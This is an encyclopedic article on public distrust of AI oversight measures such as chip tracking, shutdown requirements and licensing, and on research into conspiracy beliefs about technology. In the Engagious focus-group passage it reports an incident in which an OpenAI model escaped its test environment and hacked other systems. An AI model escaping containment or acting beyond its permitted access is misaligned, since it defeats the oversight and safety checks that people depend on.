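# Public distrust of AI safety measures and conspiracy framings of oversight

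## What a conspiracy framing of AI oversight is, and how common distrust is

An oversight measure for artificial intelligence (AI) is any rule or practice that lets someone other than the developer inspect, limit, delay or stop an AI system. Governments, researchers and some AI companies propose such measures because they think advanced systems could help people do serious harm or escape human control. Some people believe these measures are a cover for a plan to censor people, make money or gain power.

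Chip tracking has been read in both ways. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require advanced AI chips to have a means of checking their location before they could be exported. The sponsors said they wanted to catch smugglers who take the chips to China in breach of US export controls. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most such chips, to explain alleged "backdoors" in one of its products, and pointed to the calls in Washington for tracking. On this second reading, the location check is a pretext for letting the United States spy on foreign customers or switch off their machines. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

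The second reading is a conspiracy framing, which presents a public measure or warning as part of a hidden plan whose real aim differs from the stated one. The broader term, conspiracy theory, covers any explanation that attributes events to a powerful group's secret, coordinated and harmful acts. A claim that fits either term may still be true. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world, so anyone who said this in 1980 was offering a correct conspiracy theory. That history is a reason to check the charge against Nvidia, but it is not evidence about Nvidia's chips.

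Such framings matter because oversight depends on legitimacy, the belief of those affected that an authority has the right to decide and deserves obedience. Legitimacy shows in what people tell pollsters, in whether they comply, and in whether the measure survives. The measures in dispute are mainly these:

- In outside evaluation, a third-party evaluator (an organisation independent of the developer) tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims.
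- Reporting rules oblige developers to tell a public body about dangerous incidents or worrying test results.
- A shutdown requirement, which friends and enemies alike call a "kill switch", obliges a developer to keep the ability to turn a system off in an emergency.
- Chip tracking lets a seller or a government check where AI chips have ended up.
- Licensing forbids a company to train or release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, without official permission.
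- A pause stops work on more powerful systems, either for a fixed period or until someone has shown that they are safe.

### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

A person who objects to one of these measures may doubt that AI is dangerous at all. They may instead accept the danger but distrust the companies that warn of it or the public body that would regulate AI. Or they may believe in a secret plan. These objections can sound alike in an argument, but they call for different answers, and many people hold only one of them.

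People can believe AI is dangerous and distrust someone who warns about it without believing in a conspiracy. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), a political consultancy's May survey, quoted Elon Musk's view that the danger of AI is "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads" and then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" Many respondents took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk, who runs the AI company xAI and has warned about AI for years. Several raised, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

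People can doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk and still support rules for it. Engagious, a consultancy, was looking for messages that would win support for AI rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) draws on two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants backed six specific policies, including a shutdown switch and government testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

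For the second round, Engagious dropped the three executives and described an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and it moved them much more than the executives had. Conservatives still accepted regulation grudgingly, and they preferred specific interventions to the idea of "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or officials to mishandle them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A few focus groups run by a firm with a message to test can't establish how common these views are, but they do show that the same person can want a rule and doubt the people who would enforce it.

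People can distrust a company's motives without believing in a conspiracy. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a cybersecurity tool it judged too powerful for wide release, Altman called the decision "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI soon released a security tool of its own and restricted access to it too, which either weakens Altman's charge or extends it to OpenAI. Altman was accusing Anthropic of self-interest, which requires no secret agreement, only a company that has noticed that dangerous-sounding products attract attention.

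Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, can also happen in the open. Large firms lobby under their own names and can afford compliance costs that ruin small ones. A claim of regulatory capture becomes a conspiracy theory when someone adds that the firms secretly agreed to invent or exaggerate the danger to get the rule. That may be true, but evidence of lobbying is not enough to show it.

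A supporter of oversight who says that its critics are a front for companies that secretly pay them is also offering a conspiracy theory, and needs the same kind of proof.

### Whether conspiracy theories are suspect as a class

Philosophers disagree about whether a claim deserves suspicion merely because it alleges a conspiracy. Generalists hold that conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, while particularists hold that each one should be judged on its own evidence. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor introduced these terms in 2010.

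The particularist case began as a reply to Karl Popper, who rejected what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that wars, slumps and other social evils happen because powerful people plan them. Popper objected that plans rarely work out as the planners intend. Charles Pigden replied in *Popper Revisited* (1995) that hardly anybody holds the view Popper attacked. People can believe that certain officials conspired to do a certain thing without believing that conspiracies explain everything or usually succeed. Pigden's *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom* (2007) argues that anyone who consistently followed the common advice not to believe conspiracy theories would have to disbelieve Watergate and much other well-documented history, and would give present-day plotters a ready excuse. In *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), M R. X. Dentith defends a simple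 definition, on which a conspiracy theory is any explanation that cites a conspiracy as a main cause. So many conspiracy theories are true under that definition that being one doesn't count against a claim.

Quassim Cassam takes the other side in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), but criticizes a narrower set of theories. He accepts that people conspire and that historians do nothing wrong in describing it. He objects to what he calls Conspiracy Theories, using capitals to mark out speculative, contrarian and amateurish accounts whose function is to advance a political cause, whatever their authors intend. He thinks such theories are very unlikely to be true, and that critics who discuss only their evidence miss this political function.

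Brian Keeley had earlier taken a middle position in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999). He found no single feature that makes a conspiracy theory irrational from the start. He also defended such theories against the usual complaint that nothing could refute them, since an investigator whose suspects are hiding the evidence should expect to find little. But he objected that as one inquiry after another finds nothing, the believer has to add the investigators to the plot, then the journalists, then the courts. Eventually the believer must distrust so many people and institutions that hardly any grounds remain for believing anything.

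This quarrel is partly about words. Watergate counts as a conspiracy theory for Dentith but not for Cassam, so the two can agree on every fact and still disagree about conspiracy theories as a class. The substantive question is whether one may dismiss a claim without looking into it. Generalists fairly point out that nobody has time to investigate everything, but particularists seem to have the better case on claims about AI oversight. The facts are often checkable, since people can read bills and find out who funds evaluators, and engineers can examine chips. Deciding whether a claim is one of Cassam's capitalised Conspiracy Theories also requires looking at how its defenders handle evidence, which is most of the work that dismissal was supposed to save. Cassam's point about politics is still useful as advice to look harder at a framing that benefits somebody, and it applies equally to the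 warnings that the framing attacks.

For any particular case, we can ask who is accused, what hidden aim the accusers allege, what evidence they have, and what would count against the claim. The last question comes from Keeley and most often distinguishes a suspicion from a fixed belief. In the chip example, an independent examination of the hardware that found no hidden functions ought to lower an accuser's confidence. An accuser who responds by claiming that the examiners are part of the plot has begun the pattern Keeley describes. The answers may also differ between parts of an accusation, because a financial link can be real even if the aim that the accusers infer from it is not.

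### How common each attitude is

Of the four attitudes, distrust of the companies is the most common in American polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"). Only 3% had a lot. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey made with Bentley University, 27% trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

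Doubt about the danger is much rarer. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. Public First asked 2,064 adults a similar question in an online poll for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. That share was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who had voted for Donald Trump.

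The apparent near-agreement between the parties depends on the level of concern a pollster measures. In the poll behind YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 29% of Republicans.

About two-thirds of Americans also doubted that US government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately, according to *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026). Republicans were divided. The poll ran on 13–15 May 2026, with a weighted sample of 2,058.

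Neither party gains from this distrust. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, the polling arm of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. President Trump called the companies' warnings a hoax that same month, and 31% of those polled approved of how he was dealing with AI. An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in February and March had found the same lack of faith in both parties (The Washington Times, 2026).

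Most people still want rules for AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll results, 91% thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The second figure is more telling because the question mentioned a drawback. Many of the people who want rules also distrust the industry. If 74% of a sample distrust the leaders of AI companies and 86% want independent standards, at least 60% must hold both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 47% both worry about human survival and distrust the people building the technology.

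People who distrust the government on AI may fear that officials will do too much or that they will do too little, and only the first fear makes a story of censorship or control attractive. Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults how much the government had regulated AI so far. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% said too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. The share saying "too much" was nearly the same among Democrats (8%) and Republicans (9%). In the center's spring survey, 65% had said "too little", and the rise since then is within sampling error. Even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% wanted more regulation, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

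Most American distrust of government on AI is a complaint about inaction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a typical complaint, which a Utah science teacher made to the AP: "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Few Americans see oversight as tyranny, but their number could grow, since someone who wants more regulation in general may still be alarmed by a particular measure.

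Support also depends on the options a poll offers, most visibly support for a pause. When the *Politico* poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose continued development, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four choices, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

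The public finds it harder to decide who should oversee AI than whether anyone should. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach to AI but agreed on little about who should regulate it. Majorities told Gallup in 2025 that they favoured both government regulation and testing by independent experts. Testing by "independent" experts is easy to support because each respondent can picture an examiner they would trust. Approval may well drop once the evaluator is a named organisation with a known budget and donors.

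### Outside the United States

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide the best comparison across countries. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Support was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States and lowest in South Africa and India.

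The survey also included an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let Lundgren and Tallberg measure how much each feature affected the choice. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of selection by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. People in Germany, Britain, China and the United States preferred governments to firms. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. In the two countries that lead in AI, Chinese respondents preferred national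 rules and Americans had no clear preference.

Confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI varies far more between countries than support for regulation does. In an older KPMG study of 17 countries, published in February 2023 and reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 86% of people in China and 70% in India had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. Across all the countries, 71% thought regulation was necessary.

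Studies conflict on whether support for AI regulation is linked to trust in government. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between support for regulation and trust in government, trust in technology firms or political ideology. Support varied instead with how risky people thought AI was, and with their knowledge of AI, age, education and income. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a nationally representative American survey from 2023, found that people who trusted the government were more favourable to regulation and people who trusted AI companies were less so.

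The two surveys' results may differ because of the questions asked. Bullock and colleagues looked at specific measures, such as slowing development or banning advanced systems, whereas almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation" without considering who would regulate it. If so, trust starts to matter when a general principle is turned into a specific measure, which is also when conspiracy framings tend to appear. The surveys cannot show whether this explanation is right, because they differ in year, country and wording, and both report only correlations.

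### Sincerity, and the plot that pollsters seldom ask about

The *Politico* survey did ask about motives. About half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, The Express Tribune reported, while 26% said the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. In the other poll, 74% had little or no trust in the same leaders. If both polls describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans think the leaders are sincere but still distrust them. These views are compatible, because someone can believe that a company's leaders sincerely fear their product and still conclude that the company should not be the one to build it.

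The 26% can't be read as the share who believe in a conspiracy, because a company that exaggerates to sell its product is doing something ordinary and more or less public. Someone who believed that the companies had agreed to frighten the country into rules that protect them might have picked "marketing" as the nearest answer, or declined to choose. The results don't show whether a respondent held that belief or was only cynical about advertising.

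Psychologists have questionnaires for conspiracy mentality, a person's general readiness to explain events by secret plots, but pollsters who ask about AI policy rarely include them. They also don't usually ask about a specific accusation, such as that companies and officials are secretly working together to exaggerate the dangers of AI so they can control what the public may use. Nobody can say how many of the people who distrust AI oversight believe in a plot until pollsters ask a representative sample about such an accusation, and ask the same people whether they doubt the danger and whether they trust the regulator.

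## What drives conspiracy beliefs about technology

Pollsters seldom ask about conspiracy beliefs, but psychologists study them, and much of their recent work starts from a model that Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka proposed in 2017. In this model, conspiracy theories appeal to people with an unmet need to understand what is happening around them (an epistemic motive), to feel safe and in control (existential), or to think well of themselves and their groups (social).

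A translator who runs out of work after clients switch to AI could have three motives for believing that technology firms and officials secretly arranged the change. The belief would explain a confusing event, give the translator someone to resist, and let the translator feel cheated rather than outcompeted. These motives don't determine whether the belief is true, since people who badly want an explanation sometimes find the right one.

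### How much the motives explain

*Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) tested the model by pooling 279 studies with 137,406 participants. The average correlation with conspiracy belief was .14 for epistemic motives and .16 each for existential and social motives, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive relationship.

Existential motives have a correlation of .16 with conspiracy belief, which means they account for under 3% of the variation in it (.16 squared is .0256). If we split a population in half on each measure, and scores were bell-shaped, about 55% of the people whose need is more frustrated would fall in the more believing half, compared with about 45% of the others. Even if the three classes of motive didn't overlap, together they would account for only about 7% of the variation. Imprecise questionnaires lower correlations,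 so the real relationships may be somewhat stronger, but other factors must account for most of the difference between believers and non-believers.

Experiments give even weaker support. A researcher might make some participants feel excluded from a group, then check whether they believe more conspiracy theories than the rest. In the experiments that Biddlestone and colleagues collected, the effects were roughly half as large as the correlations in surveys. Threats from the outside world, such as dangerous groups or a society in decline, had no reliable effect in experiments. Conspiracy beliefs may also strengthen the needs that make them attractive. The review cites a 2021 study by Liekefett and colleagues, which followed the same people over time and found that conspiracy beliefs made them more anxious and less able to bear uncertainty.

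The averages also cover results that vary widely. For about 90% of the motives and groups of motives, a future study could find either a negative or a positive link, so a motive that goes with more belief in one setting may go with less in another. The few exceptions include two that are relevant to regulation, political alienation (a feeling of having no control over politics) and reactance (the urge to resist anything that limits one's freedom). Feeling little control over one's own daily life had almost no link with belief (.04). People who believe in conspiracies seem to feel shut out of public decisions more than they feel helpless in general, and some presumably have been shut out.

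On average, satisfaction with the existing order made almost no difference to belief in conspiracy theories. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on who is accused. A theory that NATO arranged the Russian invasion of Ukraine might appeal to people who are content with the Russian state and repel people who are content with the Ukrainian one. Conspiracy theories may therefore come from an authority's supporters as well as its opponents.

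Single traits predict belief better than these broad classes do. *The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023) pooled 170 studies with 158,473 participants and examined 52 variables one at a time. Among the motives, seeing other groups as a threat had the largest correlation with conspiracy belief (.56). That would account for 31% of the variation, but the estimate rests on only five studies and has a plausible range of .30 to .82. The next largest correlations were with a mild tendency towards delusional thinking (.42), a habit of seeing human qualities in things (.40) and the belief that the world is a dangerous place (.39). Intelligence (−.16) and reflective thinking (−.17) had weak negative correlations with belief, similar in size to the average for the motives.

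The figure for trust, −.26, is smaller but far better supported, drawing on 40 studies and more than 67,000 people. People who trust less tend to believe more in conspiracy theories, and the relationship did not differ significantly between trust in government, in institutions and in other people. Bowes told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that nobody yet knows whether any of the strongest correlates cause conspiracy belief (Dolan, 2024, *Why do people believe in conspiracy theories?*).

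Some of these numbers are less informative than they look, because the questionnaires overlap in content. Anyone who believes that a powerful group is secretly harming the public already believes that some people are dangerous and don't deserve trust, so a strong correlation between the two answers partly reflects one belief measured twice. The two reviews also don't independently confirm each other. They draw on many of the same studies, and Biddlestone and colleagues note that the other team worked partly to replicate an earlier version of their findings.

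### Plots about devices and apps

Most research on conspiracy beliefs concerns assassinations, epidemics and secret governments. In *Deeper Down the Rabbit Hole*, Trang, Kraemer and colleagues (2025) asked whether people also hold such beliefs about particular technologies. They define a technology conspiracy belief as accepting an unverified story that the organisation behind a technology secretly uses it for evil ends. They took ten such stories from a large conspiracy forum and presented them in December 2022 to 1,007 American adults, recruited to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity.

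| Claim | Had heard it | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon secretly captures sound through Echo speakers to manipulate the population | 67% | 36% |
| Facebook Messenger lets the FBI read private messages without legal obligation | 39% | 33% |
| Google rigs its search results to help the political left | 50% | 25% |
| Drug companies manipulate Wikipedia to hide the harm their treatments do | 15% | 22% |
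| Microsoft Windows has hidden backdoors for US agencies | 25% | 21% |
| Hidden powers rigged recent US elections through voting machines | 82% | 19% |
| Official COVID-19 tracing apps have hidden backdoors for government agencies | 32% | 16% |
| The US tax authority illegally collects data through tax software to defraud people | 11% | 9% |
| Bitcoin is a secret Chinese plan to manipulate the world economy | 18% | 7% |
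| Powerful groups read and control minds through the iPhone | 17% | 3% |

Agreement in the third column of *Deeper Down the Rabbit Hole* does not necessarily indicate committed belief. More people agreed with the Wikipedia claim than had ever heard it, so at least 7% of the sample agreed with it on first hearing. They may have thought it sounded like something a drug company would do. Exposure alone does not persuade people either, since four in five had heard the claim that voting machines were rigged but only one in five agreed.

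The Echo claim also combines the assertions that Amazon captures sound when the device is inactive, does so secretly, and wants to manipulate Americans for commercial and political gain. In 2019 Amazon confirmed that its staff listened to a small sample of recordings from its voice assistant to improve it. A respondent who remembered this and assumed that Amazon uses whatever it learns to sell things might well have ticked "agree" without believing in any political plot.

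Trang and colleagues also explain why some technologies attract more conspiracy theories than others. Their model ties the three motives to features of the product and of its issuer, the organisation that provides it. People who doubt that a technology works as advertised, or who find it hard to use and understand, wonder what it is really for, which frustrates their need to understand. People who see risks in it feel less safe. An issuer that seems malevolent or very powerful frustrates both needs, because its purposes are unclear and it could do harm. The need for approval matters when people expect their friends to disapprove of the technology.

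The team tested the model in an experiment and in a field study that surveyed people several times about Germany's COVID-19 tracing app. The questionnaire included the statement "The Corona-Warn-App has a different purpose than the government claims." Both studies supported the model's main claims, including that a general readiness to suspect plots makes people more likely to distrust a new technology, and that this distrust then strengthens the general readiness.

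Trang and colleagues call this a vicious cycle, which may be too strong. PsyPost's *New research supports the rabbit hole model of conspiratorial thinking* reports on other work that followed people over time and also found that one conspiracy belief raises the chance of others. But those researchers described the effects as "very small" and wrote that the rabbit hole, if there is one, usually has "a rather gradual slope".

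### What a conspiracy mentality score measures

The general readiness in this cycle is conspiracy mentality, which researchers usually measure by asking people how far they agree with a few broad statements. Trang and colleagues used Imhoff and Bruder's set, which includes "A few powerful groups of people determine the destiny of millions" and a statement that secret organisations have great influence on political decisions. A historian who has studied Crypto AG could agree with the second statement on good evidence, and so could anyone who takes it to refer to intelligence agencies. They would score the same on that item as someone who agrees because of an unfounded conspiracy theory.

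Ordinary people score fairly high on measures of general conspiracy belief. In *Pylons ablaze*, Jolley and Paterson (2020) used a five-item scale to measure how far 601 people in Britain suspected that hidden groups control events. The average score was 4.43 on a range of 1 to 7, somewhat above the midpoint. The same people averaged 1.93, close to outright rejection, on the theory that officials were hiding a link between COVID-19 and 5G, the mobile-phone technology that networks were then installing. The two scores correlated strongly (.51), but most people who suspected in a general way that hidden groups control events did not believe the 5G theory.

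A critic of AI regulation who scores high on conspiracy mentality may still be making a correct accusation. The score measures a person's general tendency to suspect conspiracies, so readers have to check the accusation itself to know whether it is true.

### From 5G beliefs to burning masts

Jolley and Paterson studied 5G because people had started burning down phone masts and abusing the engineers who worked on them. On 10 April 2020 they asked participants how angry they felt, then showed them a short news report about mast fires in Birmingham, Liverpool and Merseyside. Participants then rated how justified the fires were and how likely they were to do something similar themselves.

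The more people believed the 5G theory, the more they thought the mast fires were justified (a correlation of .53) and the more willing they were to act (.31). Belief in the theory had no relationship with approval of violence in general (.03), so believers were not simply people who already approved of violence. It seems more likely that the belief itself made the fires seem justified, since someone who thinks a mast is killing the neighbours can see burning it as a kind of defence.

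The study is better known for its much weaker finding about anger. Jolley and Paterson proposed that belief makes people angry and that anger makes them favour violence, particularly if they are also paranoid. They did detect this path, but its effect on justification of the fires was .01, out of a total effect of .44. The study also can't show that belief came first, because everyone answered the questions in one sitting. Some people may have already disliked the masts and welcomed a theory that gave them a reason.

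Very few participants were inclined to violence. The average answer on willingness to copy the mast fires was 1.23 out of 7, and for a wider list of violent acts it was 1.04, so almost everybody chose the lowest option. These averages are somewhat reassuring about public opinion, but telephone engineers may still be at risk because it takes only a few people to set fire to a mast.

### AI as a suspect

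Research on conspiracy beliefs about AI is recent and sparse. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) reports four studies, with 1,897 participants in total, on the beliefs that authorities will use AI to oppress humanity or that AI will do so itself. The researchers expected two perceptions to matter: autonomy, the degree to which AI acts without human direction, and interdependence, the degree to which AI and people need each other.

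In the first study, a survey of 300 people, those who saw AI as more autonomous and less interdependent with humans held more conspiracy beliefs about it. Two experiments with 400 people each then varied how autonomous and interdependent AI appeared. Higher autonomy and lower interdependence both increased conspiracy beliefs. In most comparisons, perceived threat to society helped explain the effect, because an AI that acts alone and doesn't need people seems more dangerous, and people who see more danger are more likely to suspect a conspiracy. A final study repeated the first experiment with 400 American and 397 Chinese participants. It reproduced the results and also found that conspiracy beliefs about AI differed between the two countries.

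These experiments are valuable because they can show what causes conspiracy beliefs, which surveys of motives mostly can't. They also find a cause in how people picture the technology, whereas older research looked for causes in personality. The evidence that these perceptions lead to conspiracy beliefs by making people feel threatened is weaker. The experimenters manipulated autonomy and interdependence, but participants reported the threat themselves, so something else that changed along with it could be responsible.

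It is also odd to call the second belief a conspiracy theory, because an AI that came to oppress humanity on its own would not require people to have secretly agreed on anything. The belief may be false, but it is closer to a forecast.

Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, built the only questionnaire designed to measure conspiracy beliefs about AI, the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, and tested it on 788 people in Turkey in May and June 2024. They wrote 49 statements, drawing on both conspiracy theories from social networks and earlier studies of worry about AI. After expert review and statistical checks they kept 30, in five groups: global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, arms rivalry, and personal relationships. Scores rose with general conspiracy belief, anxiety about AI, and anomie, the feeling that society is breaking down.

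One statement used to measure conspiracy belief was "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans." Another was that "only a handful of humans" will hold the power in a world order that AI controls. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and has warned since 2023 that AI may take control from people, would presumably agree with the first. Many people who worry about the concentration of economic power would agree with something close to the second. Neither statement mentions a secret agreement, so a scale made of such items will count a good deal of reasonable concern as conspiracism, along with actual conspiracy beliefs.

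The Turkish results do not show how common these beliefs are, because Lin and colleagues recruited through internet forums, Facebook and WhatsApp, and the average participant was 25 years old. The sample was adequate for testing whether the statements form a coherent measure, which was the aim of the study.

### Party cues and imagined majorities

Besides needs and perceptions, politics can drive conspiracy beliefs, and it may matter more on a subject as unfamiliar as AI oversight. Few voters have a settled opinion on whether a third-party evaluator should test a frontier model. When a party leader takes a position, supporters can adopt it without studying the question. Political scientists call the leader's position a cue.

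Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how cues from a political leader affect people's views in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal version of a policy and others that he supported a conservative version. They could do this truthfully because Trump had expressed both positions at various times. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held. The effect was greatest among strong partisans and people who knew little about politics.

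People can adopt a conspiracy framing from a political leader as easily as they adopt a position on tax policy. Someone who hears a trusted leader call a safety rule a front for censorship may repeat the claim out of loyalty, even if they are not unusually anxious and score low on conspiracy mentality. Supporters of oversight also respond to cues from leaders, and may be just as quick to repeat an accusation that technology firms secretly pay a bill's critics.

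There is some evidence that opinion on AI has begun to follow party lines. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers asked what AI would do to jobs, prices and the quality of products, and sorted the answers into four patterns of belief. Hopeful respondents expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and favoured retraining and other help in adapting. Those who saw AI as a threat expected firms to replace staff to save money, and preferred measures that would slow or stop the loss of jobs. These patterns were associated with existing political preferences.

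Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division. That is plausible, but their survey did not test it. They asked about the economy, not about safety rules or conspiracies, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether leaders changed their voters' views or voters formed those views from what they already thought of markets and regulation. The Annenberg survey found the parties almost level on oversight in the summer of 2026, so there was little division to exploit on that issue then. If voters follow their leaders' cues on AI as they do on other new issues, the parties' voters could divide quickly once their leaders disagree.

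People also take cues from what they think others believe, and conspiracy believers are bad at judging this. In *Overconfidently conspiratorial* (2022), Gordon Pennycook, Jabin Binnendyk and David Rand asked Americans whether they believed various conspiracy claims and how many other people they thought did. Only 12% of the claims had majority support, but believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time. Most people make this error, which psychologists call false consensus, to some degree. Here it was very large, and it was largest among people who generally overrated their own abilities.

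This could be awkward for an authority. People who think nearly everyone shares their suspicion of a regulator may take its denials as contempt for the public, and may regard a poll that shows broad support for it as fake. Pennycook and colleagues did not study these reactions, so this prediction is a guess.

### No general rise in conspiracy belief

*Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) found no overall increase in Americans' belief in conspiracy theories, although most Americans think the theories are out of control and 59% think people are likelier to believe them than they were 25 years ago. The researchers asked Americans questions from old polls again in the same words, and compared the answers for 46 conspiracy theories over periods from seven months to 55 years. They decided beforehand that belief would count as having increased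 if most of the theories gained believers or if the gains were larger than the losses, and neither happened.

Researchers also found no overall increase in belief in six conspiracy theories across six European countries between 2016 and 2018, in Americans' beliefs about which groups are conspiring, or in general conspiracy thinking from 2012 to 2021. Even the beliefs that journalists worried about most were stable. The share of Americans who said they believed in QAnon, a theory about a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of child traffickers, was 5% in August 2019 and 6% in May 2021. The share who blamed 5G for the spread of the coronavirus fell from 11% in June 2020 to 7% in May 2021.

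The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their method. They could only repeat questions from earlier polls, and pollsters asked very few before 2010. People who had become more suspicious might also have stopped answering polls, although the steady level of general conspiracy thinking counts against this. The data end in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made AI an everyday topic. Uscinski and colleagues also exclude any theory that the relevant experts have judged likely to be true, so the study covers a narrower class of claims than the term "conspiracy theory" suggests.

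Belief in one conspiracy theory can rise suddenly even while overall conspiracy belief stays stable, because every new theory starts with no believers. So if a conspiracy theory about AI oversight catches on, the public has not necessarily become more credulous. The people who believe it may already have been suspicious of something else.

### From AI to its oversight

None of these researchers asked about an oversight measure for AI, which is a serious gap in the AI studies. A person who fears that a few people will rule the world through AI will score high on the scale by Lin and colleagues, but also has a strong reason to want outside evaluators and shutdown requirements. Someone who thinks the danger is a story spread by companies and regulators may score low, because people who see AI as an ordinary product won't expect it to rule anybody. If so, the people with the most conspiracy beliefs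 about AI may be among the firmest supporters of oversight, and findings about them would mislead us about its opponents.

The pandemic offers a partial parallel. Across the studies that Biddlestone and colleagues pooled, people who felt threatened by the outside world generally held more conspiracy beliefs (.20), but the studies about COVID-19 showed almost no relationship (.02). The reviewers attribute this to studies that measured fear of the virus itself. People who found the virus threatening were no more likely than others, and sometimes less likely, to believe that the pandemic was a hoax or that humans had created the virus. So what makes people fear a danger does not necessarily explain why they are suspicious of the people who warn about it.

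Some of these findings can be carried over to AI oversight as hypotheses. Low trust is the best candidate, because its relationship with conspiracy belief appears in so many studies and hardly depends on whom people distrust. It would be surprising if it did not extend to AI regulators. Reactance is another candidate, since a licensing requirement or a pause restricts what people may do, whereas most of the events in older conspiracy theories did not.

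The model by Trang and colleagues would apply if we treat the government that orders a measure as the issuer. Chip tracking then seems very likely to arouse suspicion, because the buyer gets no obvious benefit from it and can't easily inspect how it works, and the government ordering it is powerful and, to a Chinese customer, quite possibly hostile. Nobody has tested the model on such a case, and it would predict suspicion whether or not the tracker had a hidden function.

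*Suspicious of AI?* found in its experiments that portraying AI as autonomous increased conspiracy beliefs. Warnings about AI often present a similar picture, stressing that it may act on its own and escape human control. Advocates of oversight may therefore unintentionally encourage stories about AI plots when they describe a danger they sincerely believe in. A shutdown requirement makes AI less autonomous, which ought to calm people who fear the machine, but it could also alarm people who fear whoever has the power to shut it down. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle which effect is larger.

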